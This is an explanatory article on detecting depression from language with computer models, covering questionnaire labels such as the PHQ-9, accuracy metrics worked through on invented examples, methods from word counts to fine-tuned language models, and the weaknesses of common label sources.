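# Detecting depression from written language: reported accuracy, label sources, and self-report as the reference

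## What depression is, how it is measured, and how detection is scored

Depression detection from language uses computer models to estimate, from what a person writes or says, whether that person is depressed or how severely. Researchers collect text from many people and give each person a reference label, often called "ground truth", which is the output the model should produce. They train the model until its outputs come close to the labels, then score it on people whose text was not used in training. The label usually comes from a questionnaire that the person filled in about their own symptoms.

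### A diagnosis made from symptoms

Major depression, also called major depressive disorder or clinical depression, lasts longer than ordinary sadness and disrupts a person's life more. Clinicians commonly diagnose it with the American Psychiatric Association's *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM). The current edition lists nine symptoms and requires at least five for a diagnosis, according to *Beyond the Heart*, a 2025 article on depression in cardiac surgery. The symptoms are low mood, loss of interest or pleasure, a marked change in weight or appetite, disturbed sleep, visible agitation or slowing, fatigue, a sense of worthlessness or excessive guilt, trouble thinking or deciding, and recurrent thoughts of death or suicide. At least one of the five must be low mood or loss of interest. The symptoms must be present most of the day, nearly every day, for at least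 two weeks, according to *Depression*, a public guide from the US National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH).

Two other requirements for a major depressive episode are easy to overlook when the symptoms are turned into a checklist. The symptoms must cause "clinically significant distress or impairment" in social life, work or another important area, and they must not be due to a substance or another medical condition (reproduced in UpToDate, *DSM 5 TR criteria for a major depressive episode*, 2024).

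No laboratory test can diagnose depression. A doctor may order blood tests, but only to rule out other causes such as a thyroid disorder. Researchers have looked for a biological test, with modest results so far. Jentsch, Burger and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility of diagnosing major depressive disorder*, measured 34 markers in the blood and urine of 160 people with the diagnosis and 120 without. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, their panel scored 0.81 within the pooled group. The score fell to between 0.62 and 0.72 when they built the panel on two groups of patients and tested it on a third. Even those figures may be too high, because they used the same healthy volunteers for both building and testing. The American Psychiatric Association's *APA Releases Roadmap for the Future of the DSM* (2026) includes a proposal to add biological markers to later editions. For now,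 diagnosis depends on what the person reports and what others observe.

Shani and Stade (2025) point out in *Measuring Mental Health Variables in Computational Research* that two patients with major depression may not share a single symptom. Diagnosis requires five of nine criteria, so any two patients must meet at least one of the same criteria, but several criteria cover opposite symptoms. For example, one patient may barely sleep and have lost weight, while another sleeps too much and has gained weight. A model that detects depression from what people write about has to recognize both patients.

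### Three ways of measuring it

The first is a clinician's judgement, either an ordinary diagnosis or a score on a rating scale. In ordinary consultations, general practitioners recognise only about half of their depressed patients, according to a pooled analysis that Jentsch and colleagues cite. Rating scales are more systematic, and they grade severity in people whom a clinician has usually already diagnosed. The best known is the Hamilton scale. Its 17-item version covers the past week, and an observer rates each item from 0 to 4 or from 0 to 2, as in the therapy trial reported in *Childhood trauma and treatment outcomes in short-term psychodynamic and cognitive behavioral therapy* (2025). Kroenke, Spitzer and Williams (2001) estimate in *The PHQ-9* that it takes a trained clinician 15 to 30 minutes. The Montgomery–Åsberg scale (MADRS) is shorter, with ten items scored 0 to 6, for a maximum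 of 60. Its designers picked items whose scores change with treatment, as the trial protocol *The Ketamine Trial for Acute Suicidality (KETA)* describes.

A structured diagnostic interview uses explicit criteria to classify a person as having depression or not. Levis, McMillan and colleagues (2019), in *Comparison of major depression diagnostic classification probability*, distinguish two kinds. In a semi-structured interview, such as the SCID, a trained clinician can add questions and judge whether a symptom is present. A fully structured interview, such as the CIDI or the much briefer MINI, is a script that an interviewer without clinical training can read out. Shani and Stade treat the clinician-led interview as the gold standard but concede that it costs too much for the sample sizes that language research often needs.

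The questionnaire is by far the most convenient source of labels because it is cheap and quick. It is a self-report, and nobody checks the answers against anything else.

### Adding up a PHQ-9

The nine-item Patient Health Questionnaire (PHQ-9) has one item for each DSM symptom of depression. The person marks whether each problem bothered them not at all (0 points), several days (1), more than half the days (2) or nearly every day (3) over the past two weeks. The total ranges from 0 to 27. Here are a fictional woman's answers.

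| Item | Her answer | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Little interest or pleasure | More than half the days | 2 |
| Feeling down or hopeless | Several days | 1 |
| Sleeping badly or too much | Nearly every day | 3 |
| Tiredness | Nearly every day | 3 |
| Poor appetite or overeating | Several days | 1 |
| Feeling bad about herself | Several days | 1 |
| Trouble concentrating | Several days | 1 |
| Moving slowly, or restlessness | Not at all | 0 |
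| Thoughts of death or self-harm | Not at all | 0 |
| **Total** | | **12** |

The usual screening cut-off is 10, so she counts as a positive case. Kroenke and colleagues set the lower limits of mild, moderate, moderately severe and severe depression at 5, 10, 15 and 20, so her score is in the moderate range.

A positive screen is not a diagnosis. The PHQ-9 has a second scoring rule, closer to the DSM, that requires five symptoms on more than half the days, one of them low mood or loss of interest (thoughts of death count at any frequency). The woman has only three (loss of interest, sleep problems and tiredness), so by this rule she has "other depression", a milder category. *The PHQ-8 as a measure of current depression in the general population* (2009) describes a US telephone survey of 198,678 people. In that survey, 17,040 respondents scored 10 or more on the eight-item version of the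 questionnaire, and just over half of those did not meet its own rule for major depression.

Neither rule identifies the cause of her tiredness. Half her points come from sleep problems and fatigue, and a thyroid disorder or a newborn baby could cause both. Kroenke and colleagues expected a clinician to rule out physical causes, normal bereavement and a history of mania before making any diagnosis. Language studies rarely include that step, so her score of 12 would usually enter the data without it.

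The eight-item version, the PHQ-8, drops the question on thoughts of death or self-harm and runs from 0 to 24. The woman also scores 12 on it. Dropping the question hardly affects the total. *Equivalency of the diagnostic accuracy of the PHQ-8 and PHQ-9* (Wu, Levis and colleagues, 2020) found a correlation of 0.996 between the two versions across 54 studies with 16,742 participants, and the cut-off of 10 worked for both.

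### What a model takes in and gives out

A text-based model takes in words and outputs a number or a yes/no answer. The words may be ones the person wrote, such as messages or answers typed into a form, or a transcript of speech. Researchers in this field call both "text". *Language-Based Detection of Depression with Machine Learning* (Fisher, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), for instance, reviews studies of written and spoken language together. There are three different tasks, depending on the answer researchers want from the model.

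Detection classifies people as depressed or not depressed. Of the 129 results that Fisher and colleagues reviewed, 100 took this form, typically with a PHQ-9 score of 10 or more, or a formal diagnosis, as the label for depression. This format loses information about severity. With a cutoff of 10, people who score 9 and 10 get different labels, while people who score 10 and 27 get the same one.

Severity estimation keeps the scale. In *EmoTrack* (2026), the input is the transcript of a counselling session, and the output is eight numbers between 0 and 3, one for each PHQ-8 symptom. Their sum is the estimated total:

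estimated total = ŷ₁ + ŷ₂ + … + ŷ₈

where ŷ₁ is the estimate for the first symptom, and so on. By default the model also receives the transcript of one earlier session. The researchers withhold the client's earlier questionnaire scores, since a model that had them could do well by repeating last month's number.

Tracking measures how one person's score changes over time. If a man's score falls from 18 points to 11 over six months, a detection model that classifies him correctly both times labels him depressed twice and misses a large improvement. *LongCounsel-8* (2026), a benchmark of simulated counselling conversations over five sessions, counts a change of five points or more as large, because five points is the smallest change that clinicians regard as meaningful when they monitor treatment. Estimating change is harder than estimating a level. If a model rates a person three points too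 high in March and three too low in June, its ratings show a six-point improvement in someone who has not changed.

One practical reason to track depression from text is that people tire of filling in the same form. *Fine-tuning LLMs for Passive Depression Severity Estimation from AI Mental Health Dialogue* (2026) cites evidence that people whose depression did not improve stopped completing the PHQ-9 sooner than those who got better, so the remaining answers overstate recovery. The paper instead estimates PHQ-9 scores from conversations that people already have with a mental health app.

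### Scoring a model on 100 people

In this invented example, 100 people fill in the PHQ-9 and a model estimates each person's total score from their text. Every total is 2, 7, 12 or 17 to keep the arithmetic short.

| Reported total | Model: 2 | Model: 7 | Model: 12 | Model: 17 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 34 | 12 | 4 | 0 | 50 |
| 7 | 8 | 10 | 10 | 2 | 30 |
| 12 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 2 | 12 |
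| 17 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 8 |

With the cut-off at 10, the bottom two rows contain the 20 labelled cases and the top two rows contain the 80 non-cases. The model flags all 31 people in the columns for 12 and 17, of whom 15 are cases and 16 are non-cases.

| Measure | Meaning | Here |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (recall) | Share of labelled cases that the model flags | 15 of 20 = 75% |
| Specificity | Share of labelled non-cases that it leaves unflagged | 64 of 80 = 80% |
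| Positive predictive value (precision) | Share of flagged people who are labelled cases | 15 of 31 = 48% |
| Accuracy | Share of all people whom it puts on the right side | 79 of 100 = 79% |
| Balanced accuracy | Average of sensitivity and specificity | 77.5% |

Accuracy is the most misleading of the five figures, though newcomers look for it first. A model that flagged nobody would be right about all 80 non-cases and score 80%, one point higher than this model, but its balanced accuracy would be 50%, the same as tossing a coin.

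Positive predictive value has a different weakness because it depends on how common depression is in the group. If the model is used on 1,000 people, of whom 40 are cases, and its sensitivity and specificity stay the same, it flags 30 cases and 192 non-cases. The share of flagged people who are cases drops from 48% to 14%.

All five figures also depend on where the model's own threshold lies. If the model flagged everyone with an estimate of 7 or more, it would catch 19 of the 20 cases but wrongly flag 38 of the 80 others. The AUC (area under the curve) does not depend on that threshold. It is the share of all pairs of one case and one non-case in which the case has the higher estimate, with ties counted as half. Here there are 20 × 80 = 1,600 pairs. The case has the higher estimate in 1,212 of them and 268 are ties, so the AUC is (1,212 + 134) ÷ 1,600 = 0.84. The AUC measures how well the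 model ranks people, not whether its threshold is well chosen.

For severity, the measures use the difference between the two totals. The model is exactly right for 54 people, five points off for 38 and ten points off for 8, so its mean absolute error is (38 × 5 + 8 × 10) ÷ 100 = 2.7 points. Whether 2.7 is good depends on the group. Most people in the table have low scores, so predicting a 7 for everybody would give an average error of only 3.9 points.

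Correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together, from −1 through 0 (no linear relation) to 1. In this table it is 0.64. Correlation ignores offset, the average amount by which a model over-rates or under-rates the questionnaire total, which here is an over-rating of 0.9 points. Adding five more points to every estimate would leave the correlation at 0.64 but raise the mean absolute error to 6.1 and put many healthy people over the cut-off. For tracking, the same measures apply to each person's change between two dates. A high correlation across 100 different people does not guarantee a high correlation over time within any of them.

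### When the label is wrong

Each of these figures measures agreement with a label. The 20 "cases" in the table are people whose questionnaire answers added up to 10 points or more. Some people who score that high may not be depressed, and some who score lower may be.

Interviews by a clinician could show that the model did better or worse on these 100 people than it appeared to. If 6 of the 16 "false alarms" turn out to be depressed people who played down their symptoms on the form, and every other label holds, then 21 of the 31 people the model flagged are depressed, or 68%. If instead 6 of the 15 "correct" flags turn out to be anxious or exhausted people who are not depressed, but who marked high scores and wrote in unhappy language, then only 9 of the 31 are depressed, or 29%. In that case, the model and the questionnaire made the same 6 mistakes, which were counted as successes. The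 original table and every figure computed from it are the same in both cases.

Diagnostic interviews are a better check than a questionnaire, but different interviews don't always agree. Levis and colleagues compared them in 12,759 women who were pregnant or had recently given birth. Among women with similar questionnaire scores, the odds of a major depression classification were 3.7 times as high with the MINI as with the CIDI. This estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range of 1.2 to 11.4, because only three of the studies used the CIDI. In an earlier analysis of 57 studies in other populations, the MINI also classified people as depressed about twice as often as the CIDI.

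## Choosing the text and turning it into an estimate

The PHQ-9 has a question about every symptom, but a text-based model can use only what the person happened to write or say, so the choice of text determines which symptoms can appear.

Of the 129 results that Fisher and colleagues reviewed, 73 came from a single source, the Distress Analysis Interview Corpus (DAIC), a collection of transcribed English interviews. The other 56 came from studies that used their own datasets. Of these, 27 were based on answers to open questions, 19 on clinical interviews, 6 on text messages or chat logs, and 4 on written exchanges with a therapist.

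### What each kind of text contains

An essay, a diary entry or an answer to an open question gets people writing about their own lives within minutes, and the subject the researcher chooses can affect whether their language is linked to depressive symptoms. Tuck, Zhu and Thompson (2026), in *Depressive Symptoms Are Associated with Linguistic Features of Negative but Not Positive*, asked 457 US students to write for three minutes about either their saddest or their happiest experience. Students with more depressive symptoms wrote sad stories in a more negative tone, but in the happy stories none of the four language features measured was reliably linked to symptoms.

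The same people produce different text when they type than when they speak. In *Fabla*, Kaplan, Arconada Alvarez and colleagues (2025) had students keep a typed diary for one week and a spoken diary for another. Spoken entries averaged 469 words and typed ones 142. People who type can also edit, and may remove the repetitive thoughts that a depression researcher would want to see.

People write text messages and social media posts without being asked by researchers, and the messages and posts can cover months. But they seldom mention symptoms, and people write them with an audience in mind. *Fine-tuning LLMs for Passive Depression Severity Estimation from AI Mental Health Dialogue* compares studies in which the correlation with questionnaire totals was 0.29 for text messages and 0.36 to 0.39 for Facebook posts. Fisher and colleagues left social media out of their review, partly because depressed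 people may change how much they post.

What people write to a chatbot depends on what the chatbot is for. Sehgal, Folk and colleagues (2026), in *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories*, collected 187,093 typed conversations from 766 adults who also filled in the PHQ-8. Among people scoring 10 or more, 5.7% of conversations concerned mental health, against 3.1% among the rest. The best model reached an AUC of only 0.591. People write to Ash, an AI mental health tool, specifically about how they feel. From users' first week of typed conversation with Ash, a model reached an AUC of 0.88 and a correlation of 0.67 with the PHQ-9. The difference in AUC isn't all due to the text, because the Ash model was far more powerful and 82% of Ash users scored 10 or more, against 25% of the ChatGPT users. Staff of the company behind Ash wrote the Ash paper.

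Messages to a human therapist are just as direct, but they come only from people already in care. Transcribed interviews are the most explicit source. In the DAIC interviews, people sat alone and talked for 5 to 20 minutes to "Ellie", an on-screen character. A hidden researcher controlled Ellie in the earlier recordings, and software did in the later ones. Ellie asked about symptoms, so the transcripts contain plain statements about sleep, therapy and past diagnoses. A practical drawback is that anyone who can arrange such an interview could also give the person the questionnaire.

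When the text is a conversation, the researcher must also decide whose words to include. *Depression Detection at the Point of Care* (2026), a study of transcribed primary care visits, found that depressed patients said "I" more and sounded less positive, and that clinicians seeing depressed patients also used more first-person pronouns. Sehgal and colleagues found a depression signal in ChatGPT's replies alone. A model that receives both sides of a conversation may therefore learn from the replies as well as from the words of the person being assessed.

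### Counting words

The simplest method counts words by category. Most studies use LIWC (Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count), a program whose dictionary assigns words to categories such as first-person singular pronouns or negative emotion. It reports each category as a percentage of all words. A classifier then multiplies each percentage by a weight learned from labelled examples and adds up the results. *From linguistic analyses to large language models* (2026), a review of 180 studies, reports that such tools dominated from 2004 to 2015, before embeddings and language models took over.

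Here is an invented diary entry of 40 words:

> I slept four hours. My sister came round and I was glad to see her, but I couldn't follow what she was saying. I keep starting emails and leaving them. Nothing terrible has happened. I don't have it in me.

The weights below are invented too.

| Category | Words found | Share of text | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-person singular | I (five times), my, me | 17.5% | +0.10 | +1.75 |
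| Negative emotion | terrible | 2.5% | +0.40 | +1.00 |
| Positive emotion | glad | 2.5% | −0.30 | −0.75 |
| Starting value | | | | −3.00 |
| **Sum** | | | | **−1.00** |

Logistic regression, a common simple classifier, converts the sum into a probability:

probability = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−sum)) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^1) = 0.27

With a threshold of 0.5, the method classifies the writer as not depressed. It misses her short night, poor concentration and exhaustion because she describes them in neutral words. The only negative word it finds is in a sentence where she denies that anything bad has happened. Deleting that sentence lowers the probability from 0.27 to 0.13.

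Short texts also make the percentages unstable. In a 40-word text, replacing one other word with "I" would raise the pronoun share by 2.5 percentage points, while the average difference between people above and below the cut-off in the ChatGPT histories was about half a point.

### What first-person pronouns are worth

Frequent use of "I", "me" and "my" is the best-known language marker of depression, but the two are only weakly correlated. *A Meta-Analysis of Correlations Between Depression and First Person Singular Pronoun Use* (2017) combined 21 correlations covering 3,758 people and found an overall correlation of 0.13. *Depression, negative emotionality, and self-referential language* (2019) pooled data from six laboratories on 4,754 people, who had produced language in several kinds of task, and found a correlation of 0.10. Squaring these figures shows that pronoun use accounts for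 1% to 2% of the variation in depression scores.

The 2019 study also found that the link between pronouns and depression weakened substantially after controlling for negative emotionality, a general tendency to feel distressed. Controlling for depression did not substantially weaken the link between pronouns and negative emotionality. Heavy use of "I" therefore looks like a sign of general distress.

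Newer results are consistent with this. In the typed ChatGPT histories, people at or above the cut-off averaged 30.8 first-person pronouns per 1,000 words, and the others averaged 25.3. These averages are 0.29 standard deviations apart (d = 0.29). If pronoun use followed a bell curve of equal width in both groups, a model using only pronoun use would have an AUC of about 0.58.

The correlation between "I" and symptoms depends on the subject. In the students' written stories, it was 0.15 for sad events and −0.05 for happy ones, the latter not significantly different from zero. The medium may matter too. In the diary study, the correlation was 0.31 for speech and 0.18 for typing, but with so few students, that difference could easily be chance. None of the diary correlations stayed significant after Kaplan and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons.

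The link between pronoun use and depression also varies with language and culture. Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *The Expressions of Depression and Anxiety in Chinese Psycho-counseling*, analysed 735 typed counselling sessions in Chinese and found no relation between clients' pronouns and their depression scores. They suggest that a collectivist culture discourages talk about oneself, or that clients have no need to stress "I" because a counselling session already centres on them. *Automated Speech Analysis for Screening and Monitoring Bipolar Depression* also found no link in Korean speech from patients with bipolar disorder. Korean speakers often omit "I".

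Even within one country, frequent use of "I" can fail as a marker of depression for a whole group. Science News' *Language models may miss signs of depression in Black people's Facebook posts* describes a study led by Sunny Rai that compared Facebook posts with PHQ-9 scores for 868 Americans, half of them Black and half white. White participants with more severe depression used "I" more, but Black participants did not, according to NIH's *Mining social media to learn how race influences depression descriptions*. Models predicted depression poorly for Black participants even after training only on other Black participants' posts, so adding more such posts might not fix the problem.

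Emotion words are somewhat more reliable signs of depression than pronouns. In the Chinese sessions, clients with higher depression scores typed more negative emotion words. In *Linguistic style as a digital marker for depression severity*, patients with major depression recorded speech repeatedly during a treatment that changes mood quickly. Their use of positive and negative emotion words consistently tracked their reported mood, while the link between "I" and their depressive symptoms was weak (0.08 on a standardised scale) and not significant. There is therefore little reason to rely on pronouns when following one person over time.

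### Embeddings and fine-tuned transformers

An embedding is a list of numbers, often hundreds or thousands long, that represents a word or a whole passage. Programs learn these lists from large amounts of text, so words people use in similar ways get similar numbers. "Exhausted" and "I don't have it in me" can therefore get similar numbers without sharing a word. Early embeddings such as Word2Vec gave each word one fixed list, so "terrible" had the same numbers in "nothing terrible" and "a terrible week". Transformers, the type of neural network behind BERT and GPT, also use the surrounding words to compute the numbers.

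A researcher can leave the embeddings unchanged and train a classifier on them, which takes fairly few labelled examples. However, no single number in an embedding has a meaning that a clinician could check.

Fine-tuning adjusts the network itself on labelled texts. The Ash researchers took Qwen 3.5 27B, an openly available language model, and replaced its text output with a single number, the estimated PHQ-9 total. They had 3,111 labelled users for training, few of them with low scores. To add more, they had a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, estimate scores for users who had not completed the questionnaire, and kept only the low estimates. They then added estimates from their own trained model, which brought the total to 5,524 users, and repeated the training. On 422 new users who had completed the questionnaire, the average error, with each severity band counted equally, fell from 4.67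 to 4.26 points.

### Prompting a model to fill in the form

Prompting requires no training. The researcher gives a general-purpose language model the text and asks for the questionnaire score, either as one total or item by item. A 2024 study by Shin and colleagues, which the Ash paper cites, used GPT-3.5 on diary entries from 91 users of a mental health app. The model had a sensitivity of 62% and a specificity of 95%.

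For the invented diary entry, a prompted model might return 2 points each for sleep, tiredness and concentration, 1 for low mood, and 0 for the other five items, for a total of 7. This is a much better estimate than the word count gave because the model picks up the symptoms she describes in neutral words.

The five zeros are ambiguous because a 0 can mean either that she doesn't have the problem or that she didn't mention it. She didn't mention her appetite, for example, but the model still has to score it. If she has been eating badly nearly every day, that item would add 3 points and bring her total to 10, which makes her a case. The text also describes one night, whereas the PHQ-9 covers two weeks.

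One way around this is to have the model ask about symptoms. In *SINAI at eRisk@CLEF 2025* (2025), a language model chats with a user about one symptom at a time, such as sadness, to infer a score from 0 to 3 for each. Its instructions forbid it to ask outright whether the user is depressed. The resulting text is closer to an interview than to a diary, so it is more explicit but less natural.

### From 28 probabilities to one decision

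Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and compute a probability for every possible next token before producing one. When a model is prompted for a score and answers "9", that answer leaves out the probabilities of the other scores. *DepressLLM* (Moon, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses the probabilities of all the scores from 0 to 27.

The data are transcripts of speech. At two South Korean hospitals, 3,699 people described one happy and one painful memory, for at least three minutes each, and filled in the PHQ-9. The average score was 4.6, and 562 people (15%) scored 10 or more. The researchers fine-tuned several language models on 80% of the transcripts to output the PHQ-9 total, and tested them on the remaining 740.

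If p(s) is the probability that the model gives to score s, and d is the screening cut-off, then:

P(depression) = sum of p(s) over all scores s ≥ d

confidence = 2 × |P(depression) − 0.5|

Suppose the model gives one person these probabilities, and zero to every other score:

| Score | 4 | 7 | 9 | 10 | 12 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.10 |

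The most probable single score is 9, which is below the usual cut-off of 10. But the probabilities of the scores of 10 and above add up to 0.20 + 0.25 + 0.10 = 0.55, so the decision is "depression". The confidence is 2 × (0.55 − 0.50) = 0.10, which is very low. With a cut-off of 5, the same probabilities give 0.95 for depression and a confidence of 0.90.

Some models write 12 as two tokens, "1" and then "2". In that case p(12) is the probability of "1" multiplied by the probability of "2" after "1".

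Confidence here is the model's certainty about which side of the cut-off the score falls on, and it is a poor guide to how precise the score is. A model that splits its probability equally between 9 and 10 has a confidence of 0, although it has narrowed the score to two neighbouring values. A model that spreads its probability evenly from 15 to 27 has a confidence of 1.

These are the AUCs on the 740 test transcripts:

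| Method | Cut-off 5 | Cut-off 10 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, prompting only | 0.709 | 0.724 |
| GPT-4.5, prompting only | 0.716 | 0.749 |
| MentalBERT, fine-tuned | 0.686 | 0.735 |
| Embeddings with a trained classifier | 0.688 | 0.762 |
| GPT-4.1, fine-tuned, without summing score probabilities | 0.774 | 0.807 |
| GPT-4.1, fine-tuned, summing score probabilities | 0.789 | 0.835 |

Fine-tuning accounts for most of the gain over plain prompting. Summing the probabilities added 0.015 at the lower cut-off and 0.028 at the higher one. The paper's text gives the contribution as 0.050, which does not match its table. Embeddings with an ordinary classifier did about as well as the best prompted model, at far less expense.

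The confidence score was useful for deciding when to withhold an answer. With a cut-off of 5, the model was right about 72.8% of all test participants. Accuracy was 80.0% among the 67.7% of participants with a confidence of at least 0.5, and 92.9% among the 11.5% with at least 0.95, but the stricter threshold left almost nine in ten people without an answer. Asking the model how sure it was did not work, since performance got worse as its stated confidence rose. Some of the confident errors may not be the model's, as two psychiatrists reviewed 16 of them and both agreed with the model on 12.

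### Named factors and a linear regression

A fine-tuned model gives a clinician a score but no way to trace how the model reached it. Lee, Han and Woo (2026), in *Interpretable depression assessment using a large language model*, split the work into two steps. They first gave a language model, Llama 3.1 70B, the transcript of a DAIC interview and one question, and asked for a score from 0 ("Not at all") to 10 ("Extremely"). They did this for each of 23 questions. Eight restate the PHQ-8 items, five are about language, such as how negative the person sounds, and ten are about distorted thinking, such as expecting the worst without evidence.

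A linear regression then combines the 23 answers:

estimated PHQ-8 total = b₀ + b₁z₁ + b₂z₂ + … + b₂₃z₂₃

Here z₁ is the first answer, rescaled to show how far it is from the average, and b₁ is its weight. The researchers learned the weights from 140 interviews, a small fraction of what DepressLLM needed. The mean absolute error was 2.91 points on another 46 interviews and 2.86 on 86 interviews in which software controlled Ellie.

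Replacing the 23 questions with a single question about how severe the person's symptoms were raised the errors to 3.51 and 3.87. Asking about unrelated topics, such as musical taste and food, raised them to 5.12 and 5.45, which confirms that the model was using something about depression and not just the general character of the interview.

Most of the accuracy comes from the eight symptom questions, which had an error of 2.97 on the first test set without the other fifteen questions. The language questions alone had an error of 3.40, and the distorted-thinking questions 3.60. The three sets overlap heavily because a person who sounds hopeless scores high on low mood, negative tone and gloomy thinking. The researchers therefore report each factor's correlation with the final estimate (0.89 for low mood, 0.83 for negative tone, 0.82 for poor sleep) and draw few conclusions from the individual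 weights. A clinician can see which answers were high for a patient, but cannot conclude that one of them caused the estimate. The researchers also had no independent measure of distorted thinking to check those ten scores against.

### Which choices change the result most

The choice of text has the largest effect on accuracy. Moon and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 with plain prompting on several kinds of transcribed speech. At a cut-off of 10, the AUC was 0.578 for happy memories, 0.691 for painful ones and 0.724 for both together. The same people described both kinds of memory, so the difference is due to the words. The AUC was higher for daily recordings about mood and stress (0.784) and for the DAIC interviews (0.875), but these came from other people, and the interviews used a different questionnaire.

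Labelled examples come next, and how much they help depends on the text. Fine-tuning and summing raised the AUC by 0.111 on the memories, 0.046 on the daily recordings and 0.005 on the interviews. Labelled examples add little when people state their symptoms outright, because a general model already finds them. The choice of model to fine-tune made less difference. Six alternatives had AUCs from 0.810 to 0.846 on the memories. Changing the prompt wording also shifts results, but usually less than changing the text does.

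When the training text is poorly chosen, a model's performance often drops sharply on a new kind of text. In *Natural Language Processing Psychometrics*, De Duro, Franchino and Stella (2026) trained models on questionnaire explanations written by language models playing invented people. The trained models' estimates correlated with the intended scores at up to 0.91 on diaries that were also machine-written. On transcripts of real speech from 63 depressed patients and 52 others, their accuracy was at most 68%, compared with 55% for calling everyone depressed.

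Lee and colleagues found a milder version of this. A medical language model cut the error to 2.59 on the first set of interviews but raised it to 3.29 on the second. Anyone who tested only on the first set would have picked the wrong model.

When the training data include too few low scorers, the model's estimates shift toward the middle. The model placed only one of the 29 Ash test users with totals from 0 to 4 in that band. Its average error for the 29 was 6.4 points, about twice its error for users with mild depression. The overall error of 3.98 doesn't show this, so it helps to check the errors at each level of severity.

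Some faults are visible before a model's output is compared with labels. When Lee and colleagues had a model rate how self-focused each person's language was, it gave 137 of 140 people an 8, which made the question useless. Moon and colleagues tested a language model adapted for mental health and got no usable output for 303 of the 740 transcripts.

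## Choosing the label the model is trained and tested on

Two models that detect depression in the same posts may identify different people if they were trained on different labels. A model trained on labels from public statements is trained to identify users who wrote that a doctor diagnosed them. A model trained on PHQ-9 labels is trained to identify users who scored 10 or more, some of whom have never seen a doctor about depression. Labels usually come from one of seven sources.

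| Label source | What it certifies | What it costs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum membership or keywords | The person posted in a depression forum or used certain words | Almost nothing | Picks up relatives, advice-givers, jokes and song lyrics |
| Public statement of diagnosis | The person wrote that they have a diagnosis | Very little, since software finds the posts | Nobody can verify it, it may be years old, and people who stay silent become controls |
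| Annotators judging the posts | Readers saw signs of depression in the text | Hours of reading | Readers disagree, and they miss whatever the person left out |
| Questionnaire answers | How the person rated their own symptoms, usually over two weeks | Consent and a few minutes from every person | People misjudge or play down symptoms, and other illnesses raise the score |
| Diagnosis codes in health records | A clinician recorded a diagnosis | Little per patient, once researchers have access | Undiagnosed patients count as healthy |
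| Clinician ratings | A trained observer's view of severity | 15 to 30 minutes of a clinician's time per person | Samples usually contain only diagnosed patients, and raters differ |
| Structured interviews | The person met explicit criteria on the day | The most per person | Samples are small, and the result depends on the interview used |

### How often researchers use each source

Bucur, Moldovan and colleagues (2025), in *Datasets for Depression Modeling in Social Media*, found 59 English-language social media datasets published between 2019 and 2024. Twenty took their labels from users' own statements about a diagnosis, and 18 from people who read the posts. Six used questionnaires, three had a program label the posts, two relied on keywords and one used medical records.

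Tang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *AI in the Wild*, report a very different split for 67 social media studies from 2022 to early 2025. Human annotation supplied 76.5% of the labels, questionnaires 10.3%, clinicians or medical records 7.4%, and users' own statements only 5.9%. Part of the difference arises because they count studies, so a popular dataset is counted again each time someone reuses it. Their annotation category also includes semi-automatic labels, such as those derived from the tags on Reddit posts. In addition, 79.1% of their studies use single posts, which researchers mostly label by reading them.

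On either count, questionnaires and clinical sources together supply less than a fifth of the labels.

### Labels taken from what people post

Forum membership and keywords are the weakest evidence that a writer is depressed. Depression forums attract partners, parents and volunteers as well as depressed people, and a keyword search doesn't identify whose symptoms a post describes. Even a carefully instructed language model can make this mistake. In *From Relevant Posts to Attributable Spans* (Manduru and Domeniconi, 2026), a model told to pick out only first-person symptoms from Reddit posts still matched a general theological remark about punishment for sins to the depressive symptom of feeling punished. It also treated a clinic worker's description of violent children as the worker's own agitation.

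A post saying "I was diagnosed with depression" is better evidence because it refers to a clinician's judgement. Software can easily search for such sentences, and some of the resulting datasets contain hundreds of thousands of users. But nobody can check the statement, and a diagnosis from ten years ago is weak evidence that someone was depressed when they wrote last month's posts. Bucur and colleagues also warn of self-selection, since people willing to announce a diagnosis may differ from those who keep it private.

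The control group is a bigger problem, because researchers usually fill it with users who never mention a diagnosis, and the mental health of those users is unknown. In the large US telephone survey of the PHQ-8, 8.6% of respondents scored 10 or more. Suppose a dataset has 100 users who announced a diagnosis, all still depressed, and 1,000 controls who resemble the survey's respondents. About 86 of the controls would score 10 or more. If a model flagged exactly those 86 and the 100 diagnosed users, the researchers would count the 86 as errors, and the model's positive predictive value would be 54%. A model that only recognised announcements of a diagnosis would have a positive predictive value of 100%, although it would miss all 86 of those controls.

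Some researchers edit the text to try to keep models from relying on words like "depression". *Are LLMs effective psychological assessors?* (2025) describes removing "depression" and related words from posts in which users stated their own diagnosis. This makes the test harder, but the control group's labels are still just as doubtful.

### What the SWDD audit changed

SWDD is a dataset of Chinese social media posts from 3,711 users labelled as depressed and 19,526 controls. Each user in the depressed group has a flag showing whether they disclosed their depression in a post. The original flags marked 1,434 users as having disclosed it and 2,277 as not having done so.

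*WPG-MoE* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) compared the disclosure flags with users' posts and reviewed the suspicious cases by hand. Of the 2,277 users marked as not disclosing, 399 (17.5%) had written plainly about their own depression, including one who had posted about a diagnosis received two days earlier. Of the 1,434 users marked as disclosing, 16 had no remaining posts that mentioned depression, anxiety, medication or treatment. The corrected totals are 1,817 users who disclosed and 1,894 who did not.

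The 399 users were already in the depressed group, so the audit left the depressed and control labels unchanged. It did change the test of the hardest cases, which is whether a model can recognise depression in someone who never announces it. More than one in six of the users marked as not disclosing had announced their depression, so any earlier accuracy figure for that group is probably too high.

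Li and colleagues also had annotators read the posts of 360 users labelled as depressed, from SWDD and two English datasets, and name the main kind of evidence for each user.

| Main evidence in the posts | Users | Share |
|---|---|---|
| An explicit statement of diagnosis or treatment | 170 | 47% |
| Symptoms that recur over time | 96 | 27% |
| Several kinds at once, or an unclear mix | 45 | 13% |
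| A few isolated but intense posts | 23 | 6% |
| Too little to judge | 26 | 7% |

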